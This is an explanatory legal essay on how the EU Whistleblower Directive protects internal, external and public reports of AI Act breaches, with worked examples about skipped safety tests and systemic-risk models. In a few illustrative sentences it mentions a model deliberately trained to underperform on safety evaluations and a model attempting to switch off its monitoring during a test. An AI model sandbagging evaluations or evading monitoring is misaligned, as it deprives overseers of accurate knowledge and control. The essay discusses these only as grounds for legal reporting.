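# Internal, external and public disclosure under EU whistleblower law, applied to AI safety concerns

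## What are the three reporting routes?

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work. Since 2 August 2026, this has included breaches of the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Directive recognises three routes: a report inside the organisation, a report to an authority, and disclosure to the public. Each route has its own conditions, and a person who takes a route without meeting its conditions can be left without protection.

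An engineer at an AI company in the EU might find, while reviewing the files for a model close to release, that nobody ran one of the planned safety tests. She could report this through the company's reporting channel, to an authority or to a newspaper. Whether skipping a test breaks the AI Act is a separate question, but for now this example assumes that it did.

### How the Directive defines them

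Article 5 of the Directive defines the three routes. Internal reporting means communicating information on breaches within the organisation, orally or in writing. External reporting means communicating it to a competent authority, a national body that a Member State has designated to receive reports, give feedback and follow up. Public disclosure means making the information available in the public domain, for example in a newspaper article or a social media post.

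A report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is not "external reporting" as Article 5 defines the term, because the Office is an EU body and not a national one. However, Article 6(4) protects people who report to the relevant EU bodies "under the same conditions as persons who report externally".

All three definitions depend on the phrase "information on breaches". A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under the EU rules covered, or that defeats their object or purpose. Information on breaches includes reasonable suspicions as well as proof, and also covers breaches that are very likely to occur and attempts at concealment. The breach may be in the organisation where the person works or used to work, or in another that they deal with through their job. An engineer at an outside testing firm could therefore report on the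 AI company whose model she evaluates.

Article 5 also distinguishes follow-up from feedback. Follow-up is what the recipient does to check the allegation and, where relevant, address the breach, including investigating or closing the file. Feedback is what the recipient tells the reporting person about that action and the reasons for it. A company has seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to give feedback. An authority normally has the same limits, but can take up to six months to give feedback in duly justified cases.

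The Directive requires Member States to make private organisations with 50 or more workers set up an internal reporting channel, so a twenty-person start-up may lawfully have none.

### The two conditions for protection

Article 6(1) of the Directive sets two conditions, and a person has to meet both.

She must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time she reported it, and that it fell within the Directive's scope. Suppose the engineer's files were incomplete and another team had in fact run the missing test. She keeps her protection if the files gave her good reason to believe the test had not been run. Koivula and Koch, in an online guide to the Directive for people who work in AI, also say that protection does not depend on whether the investigation confirms a violation. However, Article 23 requires Member States to penalise people who knowingly report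 or publish false information. Article 6(1) has no requirement about motive, so an engineer with a grudge against her manager can still qualify.

She must also have used one of the three routes in the way the Directive allows. The requirements are much stricter for some routes than for others.

| Route | Who receives the information | What the route requires, besides reasonable grounds to believe the information |
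|---|---|---|
| Internal reporting | The organisation, through its own channel | No earlier step |
| External reporting | A competent authority, or an EU body such as the AI Office | No earlier step; reporting internally first is optional |
| Public disclosure | The public | Any one of these: an earlier external report brought no appropriate action in time; the person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or the person reasonably believes that an external report would carry a risk of retaliation or have a low prospect of getting the breach effectively addressed |

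The engineer can therefore go to an authority on the first day without telling her employer, although the Directive has Member States encourage internal reporting where it would work and carries no risk of retaliation. Before going to a newspaper, she must have reported to an authority and waited, unless one of the two exceptions applies. The exception for danger to the public interest (the "danger test" from here on) matters most for warnings about AI.

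Someone who reports or publishes anonymously, and whose employer later identifies them, still qualifies for protection if they met the two conditions. Member States decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports.

### What protection means and who can claim it

The core protection is a ban on retaliation. Article 19 of the Directive includes suspension, dismissal, withheld promotions, bad references, damage to a person's reputation on social media, industry blacklisting and psychiatric referrals, as well as threats and attempts to retaliate. If the engineer loses her job and goes to court, Article 21 reverses the usual burden of proof. Once she shows that she made the report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the report caused the detriment, and the company must prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. She also incurs no liability for the disclosure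 itself, whether for breach of secrecy, defamation or disclosure of trade secrets, provided she had reasonable grounds to believe that what she disclosed was necessary to reveal a breach. This condition means she can't simply hand over everything on her laptop. Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights.

A wide range of people can claim protection. Article 4 covers employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the direction of a contractor or supplier. It also covers people who have left the organisation and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. Where relevant, the safeguards extend to people who help the person reporting, to colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and to companies that the person reporting owns or works for.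 This breadth is useful for AI because a laboratory's outside testers and former staff may know as much about a model as its current employees.

The geographic scope of protection is less clear. Koivula and Koch write that EU law must govern the professional relationship. In their account, this covers both someone in the EU on a foreign contract and someone abroad on an EU contract. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a support organisation that Koch founded, applies a similar reading in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). In its example, an employee in California may report to the AI Office but gets no EU protection against retaliation. These are interpretations, since Article 4 does not mention the law that governs a contract. The general idea is still plausible, because the remedies come from national courts that apply national law.

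### How the AI Act comes in

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, in essence the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the EU market. Article 2 covers providers of general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. An American company that offers its model in Europe therefore has duties under the Act, even if its engineers in California could not rely on the Directive.

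A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can perform many different tasks and be built into other developers' products. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable of these models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, which relays a Commission statement from the end of July 2026, gives examples including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, and humans losing control of a model. The European Commission's help site for the AI Act explains that providers of the most capable models have extra duties to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks. A skipped safety test would most naturally fall under the duty to assess and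 mitigate those risks.

The AI Office, which enforces these rules, has had its own whistleblower channel since late November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the channel is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or to a provider of other AI systems within the Office's remit. They can stay anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Office commits to confirming receipt within seven working days, stating within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the report, and giving feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

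The Office also runs two complaint channels that the engineer could mistake for this one. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that neither is anonymous. The general complaints tool does not take complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, and the other channel is for companies that build on someone else's model.

Article 87 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, links the Act to the Directive in a single sentence. It provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. Without it, it would be doubtful whether the Directive covered the AI Act, because for most fields, including product safety, Article 2 of the Directive refers to a list of EU acts in an annex. The AI Act contains no amendment adding it to that list.

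Article 87 applies from 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the current form of Article 113, which sets that date for the whole Act except some listed parts that start earlier or later, and Article 87 is not among them. The Commission reads it the same way. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes its 2025 warning that a person who broke a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act had no legal protection against retaliation at that time, but would have it from 2 August 2026.

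AIWI disagreed about the period before that date, arguing that the AI Act is a product safety law and that the Directive already covered product safety. The Commission accepted a narrower version of this argument. According to Pingen, it held that some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security already qualified under existing law. The Commission's view fits the text better, because the Directive covers product safety only through breaches of the acts listed in its annex, and AIWI would have to bring the AI Act in through one of those. The dispute does not affect reports made since August 2026.

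The EU amended the AI Act only days before the starting date but left Article 87 unchanged. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that simplifies and delays parts of the Act, makes no changes between Article 77 and Article 95. In Article 113, it changes only the list of exceptions to the general starting date, which Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* confirms is still 2 August 2026.

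The Omnibus postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products like medical devices. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

### Why national law matters

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every Member State. The Directive instead sets out results that each Member State had to write into its own law by 17 December 2021. An engineer who loses her job in Munich will therefore rely on the German whistleblower statute, and one in Dublin on the Irish statute. The Directive sets minimum protections for reporting persons, which Member States may exceed, and some national laws differ from it in wording or reach.

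National laws may also fall short of the Directive. Koivula and Koch report that all Member States had formally adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission report found that several of these laws needed to improve which breaches they cover and how they protect people from retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Member States had not yet incorporated the AI Act into their whistleblower laws, and the two expected some countries to lag.

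An engineer has a problem if her national statute lists the EU laws it covers and omits the AI Act. The AI Act is a regulation, so she could argue that Article 87 binds her employer directly. Her employer could answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that under EU law employees generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company. A national court would probably try to read the statute in her favour as far as its wording permits. Article 87 does not specify what happens if the wording rules out that reading.

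## When is a safety concern about an AI model a reportable breach?

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU rules, so a safety concern about an AI model qualifies only if it points to a rule that someone has broken or is about to break. If an engineer is convinced that her company's new model could help an amateur build a weapon, but the company has done everything the law requires, she has no breach to report, however grave the danger. This holds for internal reporting, external reporting and public disclosure. Even the danger test for going straight to the press is met only if "the breach" may endanger the public interest, so an urgent danger is not enough without a breach.

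The number of warnings this excludes depends on how broadly the Directive defines a breach and how much of AI safety the AI Act regulates.

### What counts besides an open violation

Under Article 5 of the Directive, breaches include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of a rule. According to recital 42, this covers abusive practices as the EU's Court of Justice defines them, meaning conduct that looks formally lawful but frustrates the law's aim. For example, a company might run every safety evaluation it planned, but on a version of the model that it has deliberately trained to do badly. It would then have formally completed the evaluations without learning anything about the model it will sell.

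Koivula and Koch describe this part of the definition as covering the "spirit of the law", which may be too broad. Since *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), the Court has found abuse only where the conduct defeats the rule's purpose and the person also intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the required conditions. A company that tested honestly but carelessly would not be committing abuse under that test, although it might be breaking the rule itself. But Article 5 does not mention intention, so a court could read it more broadly than the recital.

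The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", even if the harm they could cause is unlikely. An engineer might think a model has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster. If her managers have decided to release it next week without a risk assessment that the AI Act requires, the breach is close to certain and she can report it now. This matters for AI because a warning is most useful before release. A general sense that the company is careless and will eventually break some rule would not be enough.

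Reasonable suspicions are enough, but recital 43 excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". An engineer who found a gap in the evaluation logs is therefore in a much better position than one who only heard that another team had cut corners. The recital also excludes information that is already fully public. AI companies often publish long reports on how they tested a model, and pointing to a bad result in such a report reveals nothing new, but someone who knows that the published result is false does have new information to report.

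Finally, she can be wrong about the law, because recital 43 includes acts that the person "has reasonable grounds to consider as breaches". The Directive does not specify how much legal knowledge a court should expect of her. Recital 32 refers to the circumstances and the information available to the person, which suggests that a court would forgive an engineer's mistake more readily than a compliance lawyer's.

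The whistleblower must still have had some reason to think that a rule was at stake. If her report describes the company's conduct as legal but reckless, she will struggle to argue later that she thought it was a breach. Koivula and Koch advise people to state which rules they believe the company is violating, and for AI concerns this may be the most useful advice in their guide.

National laws do not always include these extensions. The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024), a review of the national whistleblower statutes, found that several Member States had left out conduct that defeats a rule's purpose. Several had also omitted reasonable suspicions, breaches that are very likely to occur or attempts at concealment. An early warning about an unreleased model relies on these parts of the definition.

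National law can also be broader than the Directive. The Commission found that a large majority of Member States had extended their statutes to further areas, and that several covered all serious breaches of national law that may harm the public interest. Some national laws also protect reports that don't involve a breach. Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, and French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest. An engineer in Ireland or France may therefore be protected for a warning that the Directive alone would not cover.

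### Which concerns match a duty in the AI Act

For the most capable models, the main provision that a provider can breach is Article 55 of the AI Act. It places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and each duty corresponds to a familiar kind of safety concern.

| Safety concern | Duty under Article 55 | What the breach would be |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested whether the model can carry out cyberattacks | Evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing | The missing or outdated test |
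| Tests revealed a dangerous capability and managers ignored it | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" | The failure to assess the risk or reduce it |
| The model contributed to a death and the company kept quiet | Track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" | The missing or late report |
| An outsider could easily steal the model | Ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure | The weak protection, even if nobody has stolen anything |

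In each row, the breach lies in what the company did or failed to do. A capability is never a breach in itself.

Breaches of the evaluation and cybersecurity duties are probably the easiest to report, because an insider can often see from the files or the access controls that something is missing. Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity as their example of a reportable violation.

The duty to report incidents covers only serious incidents, which Article 3 of the AI Act defines by their results, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a model tries to switch off its monitoring during a test and fails, the attempt has had no such result, so the company does not breach this duty by not reporting it. The company could still breach its duty to mitigate risks if it learned of the attempt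 and did nothing.

That duty to mitigate is the broadest and vaguest of the four. Recital 110 of the AI Act notes that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities, but Article 55 sets no level to which a provider must reduce them. If an engineer thinks the safeguards are too weak and the company's risk team thinks they are adequate, she may never learn who was legally right. But to be protected, she only needs to show that her suspicion was reasonable.

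The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, provides some of this detail. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and those that do not rely on it must show compliance by other adequate means. Departing from the Code is therefore not in itself a breach of the Act. Article 101 supports this reading, because the Commission fines providers for infringing the Act and considers their commitments under the Code when it sets the amount.

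A departure from the Code can still be good evidence of a breach. If a company relies on the Code to show that it meets Article 55, an engineer who sees it ignoring the Code has reasonable grounds to suspect that it does not meet Article 55. The inference is weaker if the company never signed the Code, since it may meet Article 55 in another way.

Whether a departure from the Code is a reportable breach also depends on the commitment. Commitment 8 requires providers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, including who owns a risk, who monitors it and who oversees the process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting this commitment, concentrates on the rule for allocating these roles because that rule most needs clarification. An engineer who discovers that nobody at her company is responsible for the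 risks of its newest model has found a clear departure from the Code. To show that this also breaches Article 55, she would have to argue that a company cannot assess and mitigate risks for which nobody is responsible.

### The same finding at two companies

Imagine two companies in Paris, A and B, each about to release a general-purpose model. Testers at each company find that its model can, without human help, discover and exploit an unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use. Managers at both companies read the result and release the model anyway, with no added safeguards.

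Company A trained its model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Above that amount, Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk, so Article 55 applies. Company A knew of a serious risk and did nothing to reduce it, which breached its Article 55 duty to mitigate. Its engineer can report the release, and she could have reported it the week before as a very likely breach.

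Company B trained a smaller model with less computing power, and the Commission has not designated the model as one with systemic risk, so Article 55 does not apply. Company B still has the basic duties of every general-purpose model provider under Article 53, such as keeping technical documentation that includes test results, and it has met them. On these facts, it has not broken the AI Act, although the danger to the hospitals is the same.

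Company B's engineer has one good argument left, which is that the computing threshold is only a presumption. A model also has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a provider that knows its model meets this condition must notify the Commission within two weeks. If Company B's model rivals the leading models across many tasks, the engineer could reasonably believe that the company should have notified the Commission and followed Article 55. The argument is much weaker if the model is only good at hacking.

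The result at Company A would also change if its managers had acted on the finding. If they had trained the model to refuse such requests, tested that the refusals held up and restricted access, the company would probably have met its duty. An engineer who still thought the release was too dangerous would then be in much the same position as the engineer at Company B.

### Models used only inside the company

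AI companies also use models they have not released, for example to write code or help with research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls this internal deployment, meaning that only the company that developed the model has access to it. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, considers automating AI research one of the most consequential uses of such models. But it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to internally deployed models.

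The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are the products or tools built around a model. It covers providers who place a system on the EU market and those who put one into service, which includes supplying it for their own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market. A company could therefore argue that a model it has not released is outside the Act, so Article 55 does not apply.

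Apollo Research finds this argument unpersuasive. Under recital 97 of the AI Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Inside a leading AI company, models usually run as part of such a system, because staff need an interface, tools and permissions to use them. Recital 97 makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some internal uses as placing on the market, including uses essential for providing a service to others.

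The company has two further arguments. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or in service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads this second exclusion narrowly. It borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, where scientific research means work under controlled conditions at laboratory scale, and concludes that research aimed at developing a product does not qualify. It concedes that the Commission might adopt a wider definition. A more basic weakness in the case for coverage is that it relies heavily on a recital. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law without creating duties.

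Apollo Research treats the question as open, as do Koivula and Koch. The case for coverage seems fairly strong for a systemic-risk model that staff in the EU use every day to build the company's products. The case is weak for a version that researchers are still testing, unless a release in breach of the Act is very likely. Coverage is also less certain when the model runs outside the EU, although Apollo Research suggests that the Act could apply if staff in the EU use its output.

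This uncertainty hurts a reporting person less than it might seem, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the Act applies, and the Commission's own explanations support that belief. Her larger problem may be that the authority receiving the report decides it has no power to act.

### Duties that the EU has postponed

The Omnibus created another gap by postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. A company that sells a hiring tool without adequate human oversight cannot breach those requirements before December 2027. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the compromise text from May, attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities, which are unrelated to the danger to job applicants.

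If the tool is already on sale, an engineer probably could not report the missing oversight now as a breach that is very likely to occur in December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the requirements apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the breach may never happen if the company does not change the tool. Tools intended for public authorities are an exception, but their providers have until August 2030 to comply. The argument is better in principle for a tool that the company plans to launch in 2028, but the company still has plenty of time to fix the problem.

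She would also find it hard to argue that selling the tool early defeats the purpose of the rules, because the legislature chose to exempt existing systems. A mistake about the date is a more promising ground, because the EU changed the date only days before the original deadline. Someone who reported in early August 2026 could reasonably have believed that the requirements had just started to apply.

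Other parts of the AI Act already apply. The bans on certain AI practices, such as harmful manipulation, have applied since February 2025. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, identifies transparency as the main new area from 2 August 2026, including the rules on telling people that content is AI-generated. Companies whose content generators were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output. Similarly, providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their duties for those models. An engineer should therefore check when a model came onto the market before reporting a missing evaluation.

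If the AI Act does not apply, one of the other laws that the Directive covers may, such as those on product safety, data protection or network security. A company that trains a model on customers' private messages without a legal basis breaks data protection law, whatever the model's size. Poor security at a cloud provider that hosts models could break the EU's network security rules. Under Recital 19, if the EU has replaced an act on the Directive's list, the reference to it counts as a reference to the new act. But these other laws were not written for dangerous capabilities, and they would not help Company B's engineer unless the release also broke one of them.

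### Should the law protect warnings about danger instead?

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies for voluntary commitments, including an anonymous process for raising "risk-related concerns" with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other processes had failed. Employees would not have to identify a broken rule to be covered by these commitments.

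Two American texts treat danger as an alternative to breach as a ground for protected reporting. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 and that is still pending, would protect reports about violations of federal law or about a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports that a developer has violated that law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 also clearly covers internal deployment, since, as Apollo Research points out, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

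The best argument for including danger is that AI changes faster than legislation. People are likely to discover a new risk before any rule covers it, and their warnings may be the ones the public most needs. A related problem is that the law can treat equally dangerous models differently, as in the example of the two companies in Paris. The EU also changed what is reportable when it postponed the duties.

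The main drawback of a danger test is that somebody has to decide what counts as danger. Researchers disagree deeply about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a judge in an employment case is badly placed to settle the matter. American courts have experience with such wording because the statute that protects federal employees uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A warning that a future model might escape human control could easily fail on likelihood and timing.

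SB 53 sets an even higher threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also come from one of a few causes, such as help with a biological weapon. The law's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

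Under a breach test, if Article 55 requires an evaluation and nobody carried it out, the reporting person does not have to show that the model is dangerous, and she may be protected even if it turns out to be harmless. The authority knows what it can do with her report because it has powers to enforce the rule. Employers can also read in advance what their staff may report. A breach test suits the Directive's stated purpose well, which is to improve the enforcement of EU law.

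The two approaches usually give the same result for the largest models. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a serious danger that a provider ignores will usually be a breach as well. The approaches give different results for smaller models like Company B's, for experimental models inside a company and for systems where the EU has postponed the duties.

The American texts also protect fewer kinds of disclosure. Both cover reports to managers and public authorities, but neither covers disclosure to the press. Under the pending bill, Company B's engineer would have a good case if she reported the threat to hospitals to a federal regulator, but not if she told a newspaper. Her report to the regulator would likely qualify because it concerns a specific flaw in specific software.

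In Europe, she could fall back on the right to freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that whistleblowers may deserve protection for revealing conduct that is legal but reprehensible, or information that contributes to a debate of public interest. But in each case the Court weighs the public interest in the information against the harm to the employer, so she could not know beforehand whether she would win.

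## Must an employee report inside the company first?

An engineer who discovers a breach at an AI company can report it to an authority without reporting it internally first, and she needs no special reason to do so. Article 10 of the Directive allows external reporting either after an internal report or directly. Article 7(2) favours internal reporting, but it places a duty only on Member States, which must encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and "the reporting person considers that there is no risk of retaliation".

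An employer cannot turn this encouragement into a duty. If a staff handbook requires employees to raise every safety concern internally before contacting a regulator, an engineer who goes straight to the regulator keeps her protection, because Article 24 prevents company policies from limiting her rights. A company that disciplined her for skipping the internal step would be retaliating, and Article 23 requires Member States to penalise both retaliation and attempts to hinder reporting.

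Member States cannot make internal reporting compulsory, since Article 25 lets them depart from the Directive only in the reporting person's favour. A 2016 French law required most employees to report internally first, but France dropped that requirement in 2022 when it amended the law to implement the Directive. German law lets people choose between internal and external reporting, but recommends the internal channel where it would work and they do not fear reprisals.

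### How the EU settled the order

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) would have required most employees to report inside the company first, which the adopted directive does not. Under Article 13 of the proposal, an employee who went straight to an authority qualified for protection only if an exception applied, for example because the company had no channel or because using it could jeopardise an investigation. The Commission also cited a 2017 public consultation in which 85% of respondents believed that workers rarely or very rarely report threats to the public, because they fear legal and financial consequences. This was a reason to doubt the proposed rule, since people with that fear are unlikely to want to start with their employer.

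National governments, which negotiate through the Council, kept the compulsory step. Their position of 25 January 2019, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), provided that reporting persons "shall first" use internal channels. Contractors, shareholders and other non-employees were exempt, and employees could go directly to an authority in certain cases, such as a "high risk of retaliation" or a low prospect that the company would address the breach. Governments do not seem to have disagreed much about the order of the routes. An earlier note from the Council of the European Union (2019) reported that by the end of 2018 a large majority of delegations could support almost all the operative provisions, except those on the legal basis and on which breaches to cover.

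The Council defended compulsory internal reporting partly because the people closest to a problem can often fix it soonest. This is a good reason to report internally when managers want to fix the problem. But an employee who expects a quick fix already has a good reason to start there, so the argument supports encouraging internal reporting better than it supports requiring it.

The Council also wanted to prevent "unjustified reputational damage from public disclosure". This is a reason to put conditions on going to the press, but a much weaker reason to make employees report internally before going to an authority, because the authority receives the report in confidence and, under the final Directive, must protect the accused company's identity while it investigates.

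The main arguments against requiring employees to report internally first were that they might suffer retaliation and that managters might conceal the breach. The Council accepted both arguments, but only as grounds for exceptions, so employees would have borne the risk of misjudging whether an exception applied. Under the January text, an engineer who went to a regulator because she feared dismissal could have lost her protection if a court later decided that the risk was real but not "high".

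The European Parliament wanted people to be free to choose between internal and external reporting, and it largely prevailed. According to a second document with the same title, the Council of the European Union's note of 14 March 2019, governments gave their negotiators more flexibility on the reporting channels on 6 March, and a final round of talks settled the outstanding political issues on 11 March. Under the deal, Member States would encourage internal reporting, but people who went directly to an authority would keep their protection. Parliament approved the final text by 591 votes to 29, with 33 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation.

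Recital 62 of the Directive keeps much of the Council's list of exceptions, but as reasons to report to an authority rather than inside the company. The engineer does not have to prove any of these reasons, but they can help her decide where to report.

### When an authority is the better choice

According to recital 62, an authority is better placed to act where the person with ultimate responsibility is involved in the breach. At an AI company, the most senior executives are likely to decide whether to release a major model. If the chief executive has approved a release without the evaluation that Article 55 of the AI Act requires, a compliance officer who receives an internal report has to investigate the person who runs the company. The Directive requires an impartial person or department to follow up, and a company may hire an outside firm to run its channel, but neither can overrule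 the chief executive, though the board might be able to. If a team leader quietly dropped the evaluation to meet a deadline, an internal report is more likely to work, because the executives may not know about the breach and have good reason to correct it.

Recital 62 also mentions the risk that someone will conceal or destroy evidence. Most evidence of a breach at an AI company would be digital, such as evaluation logs, internal messages and saved versions of a model. The company controls all of it and can cut off the engineer's access within minutes. If she suspects that colleagues deliberately trained a model to do badly on its safety tests, the saved version they tested may be the best proof, and an internal report could give them time to replace it. The company may also destroy evidence unintentionally if it routinely deletes old messages and files.

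An authority cannot always prevent a company from destroying evidence, but it can make doing so riskier. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply or that supplies misleading information.

Another of the recital's reasons is the need for urgent action, "for instance to safeguard the health and safety of persons". This seems to cover a dangerous release planned for Friday, though the company could postpone it in an afternoon, while an authority must first understand and check the report. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but it is unlikely to do so within days on the basis of one person's report. Urgency is therefore a reason to go to an authority mainly when the managers who could stop the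 release already know about the problem and intend to go ahead. If the engineer is unsure, she can report to both the company and an authority on the same day, because the Directive does not require her to wait for one before trying the other.

The remaining reason is the risk of retaliation, including retaliation that follows a breach of confidentiality. This risk can be high at an AI company even if the compliance officer is careful, because very few people may have seen a particular test result. If three engineers ran the evaluation, any question about it suggests that one of them made the report. An authority has the same problem once it starts asking questions, but it can request a wide range of files to hide what prompted its questions.

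### When internal reporting works better

Internal reporting is usually better for a fault that the company's own engineers can fix the same day. For example, a configuration error might leave a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model, open to anyone with a link. This could breach the cybersecurity duty in Article 55 of the AI Act. The security team could close the gap in minutes, while an authority has seven days just to acknowledge a report. The same applies if a software update accidentally switches off a safety filter. The employee can still go to an authority afterwards if the company hides what happened or lets it happen again.

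An internal report can also clear up a misunderstanding. The evaluation missing from the engineer's files may be in another team's folder, and a single question could settle the matter.

A company can also act on a danger when no rule has been broken. The engineer at Company B, whose model posed a danger to hospitals without breaching the AI Act, would gain little by reporting to a regulator that has no power to intervene. Her managers could still delay the release, although the Directive would probably not protect her from retaliation for asking them to.

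An engineer who reports internally should use the official channel. Article 6 of the Directive protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the company's reporting channels and procedures. A message to her manager fits the broad definition of internal reporting in Article 5, but her employer could argue that it is not protected because it did not go through the channel. Using the channel avoids this argument and gives her a dated record, because the company has to acknowledge the report. If the company then does nothing, she would normally go to an authority next rather than to the press.

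Some people have no internal channel to use. Companies must open their channels to their own workers, but Article 8 makes access for contractors and other outsiders optional. A tester at an outside evaluation firm may therefore have to report to an authority first, and someone at a start-up too small to be required to have a channel may have to do the same.

### Where an AI report can go

The right recipient depends mainly on what kind of AI the breach concerns. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, an engineer can report to the Office as freely as to a national authority, without reporting internally first. The European Commission accepts these reports in any EU language, with supporting documents.

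Article 6(4) protects the person who reports, but it does not regulate how the Office handles the report. The Directive's rules on follow-up, feedback and secure channels apply to national authorities, so the Office's deadlines and confidentiality rules are its own commitments. AIWI, which gave limited input on the channel's policies, writes that the Office voluntarily adopted the Directive's confidentiality standards for national authorities. It adds that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and that the Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. When the channel opened, AIWI acknowledged that it could not verify these protections in practice and that the Office had yet to prove it could enforce the Act.

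The Office also invites some reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes it as welcoming information on activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as well as on possible violations of the AI Act. Company B's engineer could make such a report, but she would probably have to rely on the Office to keep her identity confidential.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. For example, the AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A report about such a system would go to the national authority that enforces the ban, or to a general whistleblowing office such as the one at Germany's Federal Office of Justice. Reports about the misuse of personal data would go to the data protection authority.

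A report sent to the wrong authority can still reach the right one. Under Article 11(6) of the Directive, a national authority that has no power over the breach must pass the report securely to the competent authority and tell the person who made it. This duty might not cover transfers to the AI Office, which is not a competent authority in the Directive's sense. A separate provision covers transfers to EU bodies, but only "where provided for under Union or national law". An engineer with a concern about a general-purpose model is therefore better off reporting directly to the Office. AIWI expects the Office to refer cases outside its remit to national channels.

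### What whistleblowers have done in practice

Some evidence exists on the order in which whistleblowers use these routes, although little of it comes from AI companies. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that 15 of 30 whistleblowers first reported internally and 15 first went outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Under the Council's January 2019 rule, most of those who started outside would have needed an exception to be protected.

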